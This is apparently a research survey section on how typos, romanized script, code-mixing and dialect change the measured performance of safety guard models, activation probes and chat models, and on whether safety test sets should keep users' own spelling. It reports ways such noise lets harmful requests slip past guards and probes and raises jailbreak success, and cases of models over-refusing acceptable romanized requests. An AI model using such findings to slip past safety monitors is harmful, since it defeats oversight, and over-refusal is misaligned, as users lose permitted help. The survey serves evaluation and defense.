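| Guard | Misses, clean | Misses, altered | False alarms, clean | False alarms, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 14% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 12% | 31% | 3% | 5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety 4B | 10% | 16% | 9% | 11% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro 0.6B | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
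| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

Twelve of the 15 guards missed more harmful requests after the alterations, by between 6 and 19 percentage points. The three exceptions are all Llama Guard models. Llama Guard 4 flagged more harmful and harmless prompts alike after the alterations. Its miss rate on harmful requests fell from 38% to 16%, while its false alarms rose from 7% to 24%. Its inflation is −22 points, so it would look worse on cleaned Russian prompts than on raw ones if users wrote like the altered prompts.

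Llama Guard 3 8B responds to noise differently in different languages. In English, typos made it miss more harmful requests but never raised its false alarm rate above 2%. In Russian, alterations made it miss slightly fewer harmful requests and flag more harmless ones. Its developers don't list Russian as a supported language, and it misses 43% of harmful Russian requests even when they are unaltered, so there are fewer correct detections for noise to disrupt. The two studies also altered the requests differently. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to assume that an English result holds for another language.

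The F1 scores in the same comparison are misleading. Llama Guard 4's F1 on harmful requests rises from 0.49 on clean text to 0.78 on altered text, but most of that rise comes from the mix of requests, because about 8% of the clean set is harmful, compared with 43% of the altered set. If 43% of the clean set were harmful and the model's error rates stayed the same, its F1 would be about 0.72. An evaluator who compares raw and cleaned prompts by F1 needs the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, or should compare the two error rates directly.

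The false alarm rates for clean and altered requests also aren't directly comparable, because the clean figure covers 4,234 harmless requests, while the altered versions come from only about 450 of them, which were harder to begin with. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 5.3% of those 450 in their clean form, but only 1.6% of the whole clean pool. Between the clean and altered versions of the same requests, its false alarm rate rose from 5.3% to 13.9% and its miss rate from 4.1% to 12.3%.

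Oblakov and colleagues also break down their own guard's errors by alteration. The first row below gives the matched clean requests.

| Alteration | Misses | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| All lower case | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Inserted symbols | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Replaced symbols | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 12.5% | 26.2% |

Writing prompts in lower case made almost no difference to misses and slightly reduced false alarms, so for this guard it hardly matters whether a test set maker restores missing capitals. But converting messages typed in all capitals to lower case would hide many false alarms.

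The guard's developers trained it on harmful and harmless examples of most of these alterations so that it wouldn't learn to treat odd text as a sign of harm. They still couldn't reduce missed harmful requests and false alarms on altered text at the same time. Over six rounds of added training data, changes that reduced one error repeatedly increased the other.

Training on one kind of noise may also fail to help with a close variant. An earlier version of the guard was trained on text that simulated typing in the wrong keyboard layout, but a handful of letters were changed differently than in the test. That version missed 67.5% of the harmful requests that the test altered this way. The miss rate fell to 12.5% after the developers matched the two simulations. They also rebalanced the training data, so the mismatch may not explain the whole drop. Still, a guard's good result on simulated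 typos may partly reflect training on typos from the same program. The developers also wrote this test set and used it during development, which probably favors their guard.

### Probes that read a chat model's internal state

The linear probe that David and colleagues tested lacked the chat model's tolerance for typos, even though a probe builds on the chat model's own processing of the text. The probe lacked this tolerance because it read only the last token of the message. Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, a post by the same team, describes this design as the baseline that their security company deploys.

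They trained linear probes on 168,440 prompts, about a third of them malicious, from 29 datasets. They then added up to five everyday slips to each test prompt, such as a wrong letter near the end, a stray capital, or a period in place of a question mark. The changes averaged 3.3 character edits per message and lowered detection from 97.4% to 85.4% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

AUC, a common measure of ranking quality, barely reflected this loss. It is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925. That small drop means the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose almost fourfold, from 0.2% to 0.75%. Many of the new errors involve malicious prompts whose scores fell below the strict threshold. At a looser false alarm rate of 5%, detection fell by only 2.8 points.

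David and colleagues reset the threshold for the misspelled prompts to keep false alarms at 1%, so the whole loss appears as misses. An operator who leaves the threshold alone may see both misses and false alarms. Typos also raised the maliciousness scores of some harmless prompts, with 5% of them gaining at least 0.185 on a scale from 0 to 1.

#### How a typo moves the score

At each token, the chat model's activations form a vector **x**. A linear probe computes a score **w**·**x** + *b*, where **w** and *b* are fixed by training, and flags the prompt if the score is high enough. A typo hardly changes the length of **x**, which can be called *R*, but turns it by some angle θ. The vector therefore moves a distance of

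2*R* sin(θ/2)

and the score can change by at most that distance times the length of **w**.

In three chat models, a typo turned the vector at the misspelled token by an average of 43° to 56°. A 50° turn moves the vector by about 85% of its length. For comparison, the vectors at the ends of two unrelated prompts were about 35° apart, a distance of roughly 60% of their length. Ten tokens after a wrong letter, the angle was down to 4.7°, or about 8% of the vector's length.

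The wrong letters in these measurements did not change the number of tokens in the word, so a typo can disturb the activations without splitting a word into more tokens.

For a probe that reads only the last token, the position of an error can matter more than how bad it looks. Replacing the final question mark with a period turned the vector the probe reads by 7.9°, more than the wrong letter ten tokens earlier did, although a human reader would hardly notice the period. Correcting only the closing punctuation in a test set may therefore change such a probe's score.

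#### Repairs

One fix is to train the probe on text with similar typos. This raised detection on misspelled prompts from 85.4% to 93.8%, recovering about 70% of the drop caused by typos. Detection on clean prompts did not fall.

Taking the probe's reading later worked better. The system adds about 30 tokens of neutral text after the user's message, takes the reading at the end of that text, and then discards the text so that it doesn't affect the chat model's answer. After David and colleagues retrained the probe for this position, it caught 99.3% of clean malicious prompts and 98.7% of misspelled ones. For a single request, the extra text took less than 4 milliseconds to process.

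Probes that combine readings from the whole message also withstood a few typos near the end, but some did poorly when typos were spread throughout. With a wrong letter in every second word, a probe that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8 points of detection, compared with 6.9 for the last-token probe. Two probes that could weight some tokens more than others lost about 4 points.

All these figures come from test prompts drawn from the same 29 datasets as the training prompts. David and colleagues also trained probes with one dataset left out and tested them on that dataset. On the seven datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, the last-token probe caught an average of only 38.9% of clean malicious prompts at a 1% false alarm rate, and typos lowered that by 3.5 points. The later reading raised clean detection to 47.2%, but typos then lowered it by 4.5 points, so the later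 reading no longer reduced the loss from typos.

The averages combine datasets with very different results. Typos hurt the probe about as much as before on datasets where it did well on clean prompts, but detection could not fall much further where it already missed most attacks. Switching to unfamiliar datasets reduced detection several times as much as the typos did. A test set that keeps every typo but draws all its prompts from a guard's training sources would still overstate how well the guard works.

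### Typos that turn unsafe replies into refusals

Typos affect the chat model as well as the guard. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) made small, realistic changes to harmful queries and gave the altered queries to several open chat models. Some changes turned an unsafe reply into a refusal. Correcting the spelling in such a prompt would make the chat model look less safe than it is with the user's own text.

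This fits the experiment by David and colleagues, in which typos changed decisions in both directions. Most changes towards complying came from prompts with a typo in every second word. With lighter typos, a judge found the replies to the clean and misspelled versions substantially the same in 82% to 96% of cases, depending on the chat model and whether the prompts were malicious.

Rewording produces a similar pattern. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that 5% to 13% of harmful prompts, depending on the chat model, newly drew an unsafe reply under some reformulation. Of the harmless prompts that a model had answered in their original form, it refused 6% to 18% under some reformulation. Both figures count a prompt if any version changed the outcome, so they are closer to the "worst typo" column for guards than to the effect of a single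 rewrite.

These results weaken the claim that noise makes systems less safe overall, but they don't cancel the guards' losses, because the chat model won't always refuse what the guard misses.

### When correcting the spelling changes the result

Correcting typos hides a guard's misses when the guard relies on a few words and the typos fall on them. Longer prompts may give some protection, because they often contain several clues. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests small decision models, which aren't safety guards, with 20% of the characters corrupted. A model with 0.8 billion parameters changed 28% of its answers on short sentence pairs, but at most 3% on descriptions of patients, which contain several clues to the same answer. A short harmful request with one revealing noun is more like the sentence pairs.

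A larger guard isn't always more tolerant of typos. In the same tests, the share of changed decisions fell from 16% for the 0.8-billion-parameter model to 6% for the 9-billion one. But *LANTERN* (2026), which uses general benchmarks, found no clear relation between size and tolerance for typos. On altered Russian, the miss rates of all three Qwen3Guard models (0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters) rose by 7 to 9 points, while YuFeng-XGuard's rose by 19 points at 0.6 billion and 11 at 8 billion.

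A high score on clean text is no better a guide to how well a model handles typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models at sorting users' requests by purpose, a task unrelated to safety. The model with the best clean accuracy, Qwen2 7B, lost 11.7 points to typos, while its successor, Qwen2.5 7B, lost 1.3. These figures come from one random set of typos. However, the gap is large, and the Polish guards show the same kind of reversal.

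Correcting spelling hides false alarms when a guard treats odd spelling as a sign of harm, as Granite Guardian 3 2B apparently does. Leaving the typos in a set of only harmful prompts doesn't reveal the problem, because the guard catches nearly all of them either way and the typos, if anything, improve its score. The false alarms show up only if the harmless controls contain typos too.

Correction changes little when it only restores capitals to lower-case text. Corrected prompts also give nearly the right score when the guard is already robust to the errors. For example, the HerBERT classifier trained on hand-labeled data lost about 0.01 on noisy Polish, and the probes that use the whole message lost almost nothing when it had a few typos.

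The same test set can produce all three outcomes, depending on the guard. Someone correcting a set to score a single guard can run that guard once on each version and see how much the results change. This check can't cover every guard when the set is published, because the publisher can't know which ones others will test. That is a strong reason to leave users' typos in published sets, and to include harmless prompts that are as badly typed as the harmful ones.

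## Whether to convert scripts: romanized and mixed-language prompts

Correcting a typo restores the word the user meant to type. But a person who writes Hindi in Latin letters has usually made no mistake, so converting the message to Devanagari replaces one ordinary way of writing with another. Conversion also changes every word, while a spelling correction changes one or two.

### Why people romanize and mix languages

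Many people normally type their own language in Latin letters. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages about pregnancy and newborn care that people sent to an Indian health organization. Users wrote 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones in Latin letters. The share was lower for some other languages, at 45% for Kannada and 39% for Marathi in the sample the researchers tested.

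Young Arabic speakers text in Latin letters because their keyboards limit them or because they write Arabic script poorly, according to *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2024). *Going PLACES* (2026), for which people in the Global South wrote test prompts for image generators, links code-mixing to colonial history, which left English or French in daily use beside local languages. One prompt from Nigeria asks for a picture of a "group of dabbobi" on a ranch, using the Hausa word for "animals".

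Romanized spelling has no fixed standard. One Hindi speaker, asking the health service what to do in the eighth month of pregnancy, spelled the word for "what" first as "kya" and then as "ky": "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye". Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) point out in *BanglaShield* that romanized Bangla also loses distinctions that the Bangla alphabet keeps. Long and short vowels look alike, and several consonants become "s". A program that converts such text to Bangla script has to guess which letter the writer meant, and a wrong guess can change the question.

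Even a perfect conversion would remove the form that five in six of those Hindi speakers chose. It would also change the tokens the model receives, because a word in Latin letters generally shares none with the same word in its native script. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), romanized text took 1.84 times as many tokens per word as native script, averaged over eight Indian languages, with ratios of 1.66 for Hindi and 2.58 for Tamil. The tokenizer tested there handles Indian scripts unusually well, and a program romanized the text by a fixed scheme, so the ratios will differ for other models and for hand-typed text.

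### The same Bangla prompts in three forms

Kabir and colleagues tested how much a prompt's written form matters. They collected 10,245 Bangla prompts from six existing datasets, kept 2,049 for testing, and produced three versions of each.

- The Bangla version is the original text in Bangla script.
- For the romanized version, a translation model had instructions to change only the script.
- For the code-mixed version, a program translated the prompt into English (60% of prompts), Hindi (25%) or Urdu (15%), then swapped about 40% of the Bangla words for their translations. The new words kept their own scripts, so these prompts mix scripts as well as languages.

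Nobody checked the romanized or code-mixed text by hand, and some of it is visibly wrong. In the code-mixed version of a harmless prompt about how to request help from a seller, the program replaced the Bangla word for "help" with the English word "for". If the same thing happened to the only noun that reveals the harm in a harmful prompt, the prompt would become harmless but still be labeled harmful.

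The researchers asked six language models to classify the prompts and ran three guard models on them. The test set has 698 safe prompts and 1,351 unsafe ones.

| System | Misses, Bangla script | Misses, code-mixed | Misses, romanized | False alarms, Bangla script | False alarms, romanized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 46.8% | 60.7% | 0.6% | 3.7% |
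| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 55.5% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| TigerLLM 9B | 47.6% | 49.6% | 67.4% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Average of the six | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
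| IndicGuard 4B | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |

If users had typed the romanized versions, converting them to Bangla script for a test set would have inflated measured robustness by about 28 percentage points for PolyGuard and 33 for IndicGuard. These figures assume a flawless conversion, because the Bangla text here is the original. If Bangla speakers romanize as often as the Hindi speakers on WhatsApp, PolyGuard would miss about 56% of unsafe prompts in use, compared with 33% in the converted test set.

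Romanization affects the three guards differently. IndicGuard flags fewer prompts, both harmful and safe. PolyGuard misses more harmful prompts and flags more safe ones. Llama Guard 3 flags more of both, as the Llama Guard models did with altered Russian. Its miss rate falls by 5.5 points, but its false alarm rate rises from 1.0% to 19.8%, and it labels fewer prompts correctly overall. Converting the prompts to native script would therefore make it look slightly worse at catching harm and hide that it blocks about a fifth of safe romanized prompts.

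The safe prompts used to measure false alarm rates are easy. Of the 698 prompts, 576 are product complaints that a program turned into customer-service questions. A guard that rarely flags these may still flag a romanized question about medicines or self-defense.

Code-mixing had little effect by comparison. It raised the average miss rate of the six language models by 2 points and that of each guard by 2 to 3. The language models lost nearly the same amount of accuracy regardless of how many words the program had swapped. One likely reason is that more than half of each prompt was still in Bangla script. None of the three versions represents prompts that mix English into romanized Bangla, all in Latin letters.

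The absolute miss rates are less reliable than the differences between forms. Kabir and colleagues assigned labels by category, so every "mental health" prompt from one of their sources, XSafety, counts as harmful whatever it asks. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) also draws on XSafety, but labels a question about talking calmly with a negative friend as one that should be answered. Some of the 47% counted as misses may therefore be correct decisions. But the labels are the same in all three forms, so they can't by themselves explain the rise from 33% to 60%.

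Machine romanization could bias the comparison either way. A program spells more consistently than people do, which makes its text easier to read, but it also makes errors that a Bangla speaker wouldn't. Gemma 4's nearly constant miss rate suggests that most of the romanized text was intelligible. However, the romanization program is built on a Gemma model, which may have given Gemma 4 an advantage.

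Script sometimes mattered less than where the prompts came from. The six datasets include 108 test prompts in formal and colloquial Bangla that draw on Bangladeshi court records and news reports. The chat models responded appropriately to 53.9% of these in Bangla script and 53.1% when romanized. For prompts from MultiJail, which were translated from English, the figures were 83.3% and 64.0%. Converting the script of the locally written prompts would barely change the score, but replacing them with prompts translated from English would raise it considerably.

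### When a chat model complies less because it understands less

Kabir and colleagues also had the six models answer the unsafe prompts. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests without a guard. The last two columns cover insulting prompts that don't ask for harmful help. A good assistant should still give these a useful reply.

| Chat model | Complied with harmful requests, Bangla script | Complied, romanized | Suitable reply to insulting prompts, Bangla script | Suitable reply, romanized |
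| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2% | 40.5% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 41.1% | 80.3% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 53.0% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% | 29.6% | 76.4% | 73.3% |
| Command A+ | 32.0% | 17.8% | 71.0% | 25.2% |
| TigerLLM 9B | 39.8% | 21.9% | 75.8% | 32.8% |

The last two columns suggest that Command A+ looks much safer with romanized requests because it no longer understands what people are asking. Its share of suitable replies to insulting prompts fell from 71.0% to 25.2%. It also didn't refuse more. Its share of appropriate replies to harmful requests fell by about 11 points, so many of its replies must have been neither a refusal nor any real help. TigerLLM, a model specialized in Bangla, shows the same pattern.

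The other four models apparently still understood the romanized prompts and complied somewhat more often. GPT-4.1 mini refused a question about poisoning a fox when it was written in Bangla script or code-mixed, but answered the romanized version. Small differences in this table mean little, because the two judge models agreed in only 48% of cases on whether a reply complied, and a third model settled most of the disputes. The drops for Command A+ and TigerLLM are too large for this disagreement to explain.

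A guard's extra misses therefore lead to more harmful responses from some chat models than from others. With PolyGuard as a filter, GPT-4.1 mini complied with 20.3% of harmful requests in Bangla script and 32.4% of romanized ones, while Command A+ complied with 20.3% and 11.5%. A developer who later replaced Command A+ with a model that reads romanized Bangla would lose that accidental protection.

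### Training on one script does not carry over to another

Kabir and colleagues then trained their own small classifier, also called BanglaShield, on each form separately and on all three together. The scores below are macro F1, the average F1 across four labels from "safe" to "severe", on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test text | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on code-mixed | Trained on romanized | Trained on all three |
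| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

The Bangla and code-mixed versions share most of their words, so training on one helps with the other. The romanized version shares almost no tokens with either, so the classifier has to relearn which words signal harm. The underlying model, MuRIL, was pretrained on pairs of native and transliterated text, but that was apparently not enough for safety judgments to transfer between scripts.

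Training on all three forms did not lower the score on Bangla script, and it raised the score on romanized text by 4 points over training on romanized text alone. The requests were the same in every form, so pooling them added new spellings but no new subjects. The first column of scores should worry developers most, because a team that converts both its training data and its test set to Bangla script would measure 87.2 and not know that the score on romanized prompts was 39.4.

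BanglaVeilGuard gives some further support for pooled training. Hassan and Hossain trained a simple classifier on six forms of Bangla and placed it in front of a 1-billion-parameter chat model. Attack success was 7.3% for both standard and romanized Bangla, with 41 harmful prompts in each. It was 13.0% for code-mixed Bangla, but with only 23 prompts, the difference could easily be chance.

The pooled BanglaShield classifier missed only 0.4% of unsafe romanized prompts, but that figure overstates its performance. The training and test prompts came from the same six datasets, followed the same labeling rules, and were romanized by the same program. Most of the safe prompts were product complaints, so the classifier could also do well by learning to recognize a complaint. The experiment is good evidence that training doesn't transfer between scripts, but it doesn't show that this classifier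 would work on romanized text that people type themselves.

### Two studies that point the other way

*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) measured how often translating social media posts into English changed the labels that language models gave them. Five models labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, once as written and once after the same model had translated it. Across all the Urdu data, between 15.9% and 31.6% of labels changed, depending on the model. For every model, the rate was lowest on romanized posts and on posts that mixed romanized Urdu with English.

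Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that shared tokens may explain this, because Roman Urdu has more tokens in common with English than the native script does. But stable labels can still be wrong, since a model that misreads a romanized post may produce an equally mistaken translation and give both the same wrong label. The study also has only one romanized dataset and one mixed-language dataset. Both contain different posts from the native-script data, and the mixed-language one was originally labeled for emotion. The result, which Kara-Isitt and colleagues themselves call suggestive, could come from the posts as easily as from the script.

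Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, report a much larger effect across 12 South Asian languages and 12 models. Jailbreak success, meaning how often a prompt gets past a model's refusals, fell from 75.5% in native script to 41.6% when they romanized the prompts, and to 48.8% when lines alternated between the two scripts. It fell in every language.

The tasks in this comparison were harmless, so the result doesn't show that romanization made the models safer. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrapped Wikipedia passages in the kind of pressure that jailbreaks use. Each model had to reply in JSON, a structured data format, with a decision to refuse, comply or abstain. A reply counted as a success if the decision was to comply, and as an abstention if the output was malformed. A model that had trouble with romanized text and returned broken JSON would therefore score as more robust. When models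 could answer freely, nearly every prompt of this kind succeeded, but the study compared scripts only under the JSON format.

Some of its figures are also hard to reconcile. Sarvam 1, a model for Indian languages, returned valid JSON for 19% of these prompts and abstained on 85% of its prompts overall, yet had a jailbreak success rate of 96%. Results like this are a reason to rely on the direction of the effect more than its size.

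### Does language, script or model explain the disagreement?

The studies disagree even about Bangla, so language is not the main reason the effect of romanization varies. In IndicJR, romanization cut jailbreak success in Bangla from 77% to 41%. In BanglaShield, average compliance with harmful requests fell only from 35.8% to 34.0%, although most of the models complied more. Token counts don't explain the variation well either. Romanization raised token counts most for Tamil in the tokenizer comparison, but Tamil had the smallest fall in jailbreak success in IndicJR.

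The choice of model explains much more. On identical romanized prompts in BanglaShield, Gemma 4's miss rate rose by 2 points and Command A+'s by 39. Command A, an earlier model in the same family as Command A+, also had one of the largest falls in IndicJR. TigerLLM 9B behaves similarly in both Bangla studies. In BanglaVeilGuard, the success rate of attacks on it fell from 56% to 38% when the prompts were romanized, while its refusals of acceptable requests rose from 13% to 60%. Those percentages are based on only 16 harmful and 15 acceptable prompts per form, so they would be weak evidence on their own.

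BanglaVeilGuard provides little evidence about how romanization affects its other chat models. Its scoring program looked for refusal phrases and counted every reply without one as a successful attack. By that rule, four of the five unguarded models failed on more than 90% of harmful prompts, which leaves little room for romanization to raise the rate. Claude Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 93.8% in both scripts, but the experiment cut its replies off at 128 tokens, and Hassan and Hossain note that this may have removed some refusals.

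What a study measures matters as well. For a chat model, the rate of unsafe replies depends on two things:

unsafe replies = share of requests understood × share of those answered unsafely

Romanizing a harmful prompt can make a model less likely to understand it but more likely to answer unsafely when it does. Al Ghanim and colleagues found both effects in a 2024 experiment on Arabic, in which they sorted GPT-4's replies to 520 harmful prompts by hand. If a refusal or an unsafe answer counts as a sign of understanding, GPT-4 understood about 98% of the prompts in standard Arabic and answered 2.6% of those unsafely. In a Latin chat spelling, it understood only 43% but answered 24% of those unsafely. Unsafe replies therefore rose from 2.5% to 10.2% of all prompts. In a second chat spelling, which uses digits for some Arabic letters, GPT-4 understood about a fifth of the prompts. Unsafe replies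 came to 3.5% of all prompts, only slightly more than in standard Arabic, although GPT-4 was still much less likely to refuse the prompts it understood.

(The researchers converted the prompts letter by letter, which leaves out short vowels that people often write when they romanize Arabic. Real messages may be easier to read.)

A guard model has no such safety margin, because it tends to label harmful requests as safe when it doesn't understand them. Poor understanding of romanized text is probably why the guards in BanglaShield look much worse on it while the chat models in IndicJR look better.

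The size of the effect still varies by language. In the WhatsApp study, accuracy at sorting health messages by urgency fell most for Nepali, by up to 24 points. Models also seem to know some romanized languages better than others. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) had four recent models turn English conversations into romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Native speakers rated the Hindi at 9.4 out of 12 and the other two at about 7. Results for romanized Hindi may therefore overstate how well models handle other romanized Indian languages.

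Khullar and colleagues also provide the best evidence from real typing, although their messages are health questions rather than harmful prompts. The stronger models scored 1 to 8 points lower on romanized messages than on native-script ones. People may ask about different things in the two scripts, so the researchers also translated 453 other health prompts into both. The gap remained, averaging 5.4 points. Converting the real messages to native script closed nearly all of the gap, and converting the prompts in a test set would affect its scores in the same way.

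Using Latin letters instead of native script mainly reduced accuracy on non-emergencies. Four of the best models correctly identified 83.4% of non-emergencies in native script but only 67.4% in Latin letters, largely because they responded more often that the message lacked information. Their recognition of emergencies fell only from 66.8% to 65.4%, so a test that scored only emergencies would have shown almost no effect of script.

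### Mixed languages, and what to convert them to

Other studies report that code-mixing reduces robustness far more than it did in BanglaShield. In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) took 315 harmful prompts and had GPT-4o blend ten translations of each into a single prompt. Attack success rose from 14% with the English prompts to 26% with the blended ones for GPT-4o, and from 18% to 43% for Mistral 7B. The average blended prompt contained almost eight languages, and few people write like this. Mixing two languages had a smaller effect but still raised attack success above that of single-language prompts.

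*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (2025) found similar rises on prompts with local cultural content. Code-mixing raised attack success from 37% to 69% for a small Phi model and from 75% to 84% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Much of the disagreement may come from the studies' different baselines. Both of these studies compare mixed prompts with prompts in English, where safety training is strongest. Kabir and colleagues compare them with Bangla prompts, 47% of which the language models already missed. Adding English words to a Bangla prompt doesn't make it much less familiar to the model, and Llama 4 missed slightly fewer prompts when they were mixed.

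Cleaning a prompt that mixes Bangla and English requires choosing which language to keep, and this choice could change the score more than the mixing does. BanglaShield suggests that keeping the Bangla inflates the score by about 2 or 3 points for most systems. Translating everything into English will probably make the score look much better than the system's performance on what the user typed. Readers can't tell which language was kept if the documentation says only "normalized".

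Running a conversion program isn't enough to add romanized versions to a set that has only native script. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash left Telugu letters in 17% of the Telugu answers that were supposed to be romanized, and Qwen3.5 returned 16% of the Kannada ones almost entirely in English. A simple check for non-Latin letters would catch the first error but not the second. Another model can't reliably replace a native speaker in grading the text. A native speaker gave one answer 3 points out of 12, while a model had given it 10.4.

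## Whether to standardize dialect and informal style

Standardizing dialect or casual style means choosing new words and grammar, so whoever does it has to decide what the writer meant. Converting romanized Hindi to Devanagari is simpler because a program can do it and keep every word. The effect of standardizing on scores is hard to measure because people rarely write the same request in two varieties, so most of the evidence comes from dialect that a program or a language model wrote.

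### Arabic prompts converted to the standard language and back

Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic mainly in formal writing and a regional variety in everyday life, and many will therefore write to a chatbot in their regional variety. AraSafe, a 2025 collection by Mubarak and colleagues, has 12,141 prompts that people typed into a web page, including 1,254 harmful ones. The prompts are in several varieties of Arabic, but the collection doesn't label each prompt's variety.

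In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) used AraSafe as one source for a larger safety test set. Because the labels were missing, they converted all of AraSafe's harmful prompts to standard Arabic. They did the same with a second collection, which native speakers had written in Egyptian, Levantine and Saudi Arabic and which was mostly unlabeled.

Gemini 3.5 Flash drafted each conversion, compared the draft with the original for errors and omissions, and revised it. After people checked the harm labels, the same model rewrote each standard prompt in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. The finished set has 8,270 requests, each in six versions, for a total of 49,620 prompts.

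Another program checked for prompts the translator had refused to translate. It found 157 refusals when the dialect versions were first generated, and retries or a second translator resolved all but two. Anyone who standardizes harmful prompts with a language model needs a similar check, because the test set becomes milder if the model skips the most harmful prompts.

The main benefit of this method is pairing, because comparing six versions of the same request keeps differences in topic from being mistaken for an effect of dialect.

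The drawback is that the set no longer contains what AraSafe's users wrote. If someone typed a prompt in Egyptian Arabic, the set has a machine-written version in standard Arabic and a machine translation of that version back into Egyptian. Native speakers have checked only a sample of 120 Egyptian translations, and the checks on the other four dialects are still under way.

Missing labels were a weak reason to leave out the originals. For another part of the study, Abdelnasser and colleagues had two experts identify the Arabic variety of 1,440 model replies, more than the number of harmful prompts in AraSafe. They could have labeled the prompts the same way, or kept each original as an unlabeled seventh version. They could then have compared scores on the originals and their standard versions to measure the effect of the conversion. However, at most 15% of the set comes from AraSafe, and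 most of the other sources are translations from English or Chinese, which had no Arabic-speaking user's wording to lose.

### What Dialect Shift measures

Abdelnasser and colleagues summarize the effect of dialect in one number:

Dialect Shift = attack success rate in the dialect − attack success rate in standard Arabic

Both rates are averages over eleven harm categories, weighted equally. As with inflation, a positive number means the standard prompts make a model look safer. Dialect Shift uses machine-generated dialect, however, while inflation is based on users' own text.

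The table gives attack success rates for three Arabic chat models. Qwen3Guard judges each reply as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the rates count controversial and unsafe replies as successes.

| Chat model | Standard | Saudi | Moroccan | Syrian | Lebanese | Egyptian | Average Dialect Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 6.6% | 6.4% | 5.8% | −0.8 points |
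| Fanar 2 | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.5% | 12.7% | 13.6% | 12.9% | +1.5 points |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5% | 24.1% | 25.9% | 25.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% | +3.9 points |

ALLaM's average shift is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +0.1), but the shifts for Fanar and Karnak are. The three models rank in the same order in every variety of Arabic, and the 14-point gap between ALLaM and Karnak in standard Arabic is much larger than any effect of dialect. A buyer choosing among these models would therefore make the same choice using only the standard Arabic prompts.

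Standardized prompts are less reliable for measuring how often a very safe model fails. Qwen 3.8 27B, a general multilingual model, had an attack success rate of 1.3% in standard Arabic and between 3.4% and 5.9% in the dialects.

### Harm categories that move in opposite directions

The averages hide large differences between kinds of harm. Each cell below gives the attack success rate in standard Arabic, followed by the range across the five dialects.

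| Harm category | ALLaM 2 | Fanar 2 | Karnak 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intellectual property | 22.9%; 28.3–40.4% | 30.1%; 30.7–42.2% | 62.7%; 59.6–63.9% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 19.5%; 7.4–14.3% | 13.0%; 10.4–14.7% | 42.9%; 50.2–59.3% |
| Privacy | 4.9%; 1.5–4.2% | 1.7%; 1.7–3.7% | 7.7%; 12.1–16.0% |
| Hate | 3.3%; 1.4–3.3% | 8.2%; 6.2–9.2% | 7.2%; 6.7–8.4% |

Dialect made ALLaM less likely to give unsafe replies about weapons, but it made Karnak more likely to do so. Without the weapons category, ALLaM's average Dialect Shift would be about zero. In every dialect, ALLaM became more likely to help infringe copyright, although its average rate of unsafe replies fell slightly.

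To find categories like these, Abdelnasser and colleagues subtract a model's Dialect Shift, its average change in attack success, from the change in each category. In Saudi Arabic, Fanar's attack success on intellectual property rose by 12.0 points and its Dialect Shift was 1.5, so the increase in that category was 10.5 points above the model's average.

A small category can strongly affect the average. The published counts imply that intellectual property has about 166 of the 8,270 prompts, but it makes up one eleventh of the average. Leaving it out would change ALLaM's shift in Moroccan Arabic from +0.9 to about −0.8 points. Many of the category results are also too uncertain to interpret. Only the Saudi result among Fanar's rises in intellectual property remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

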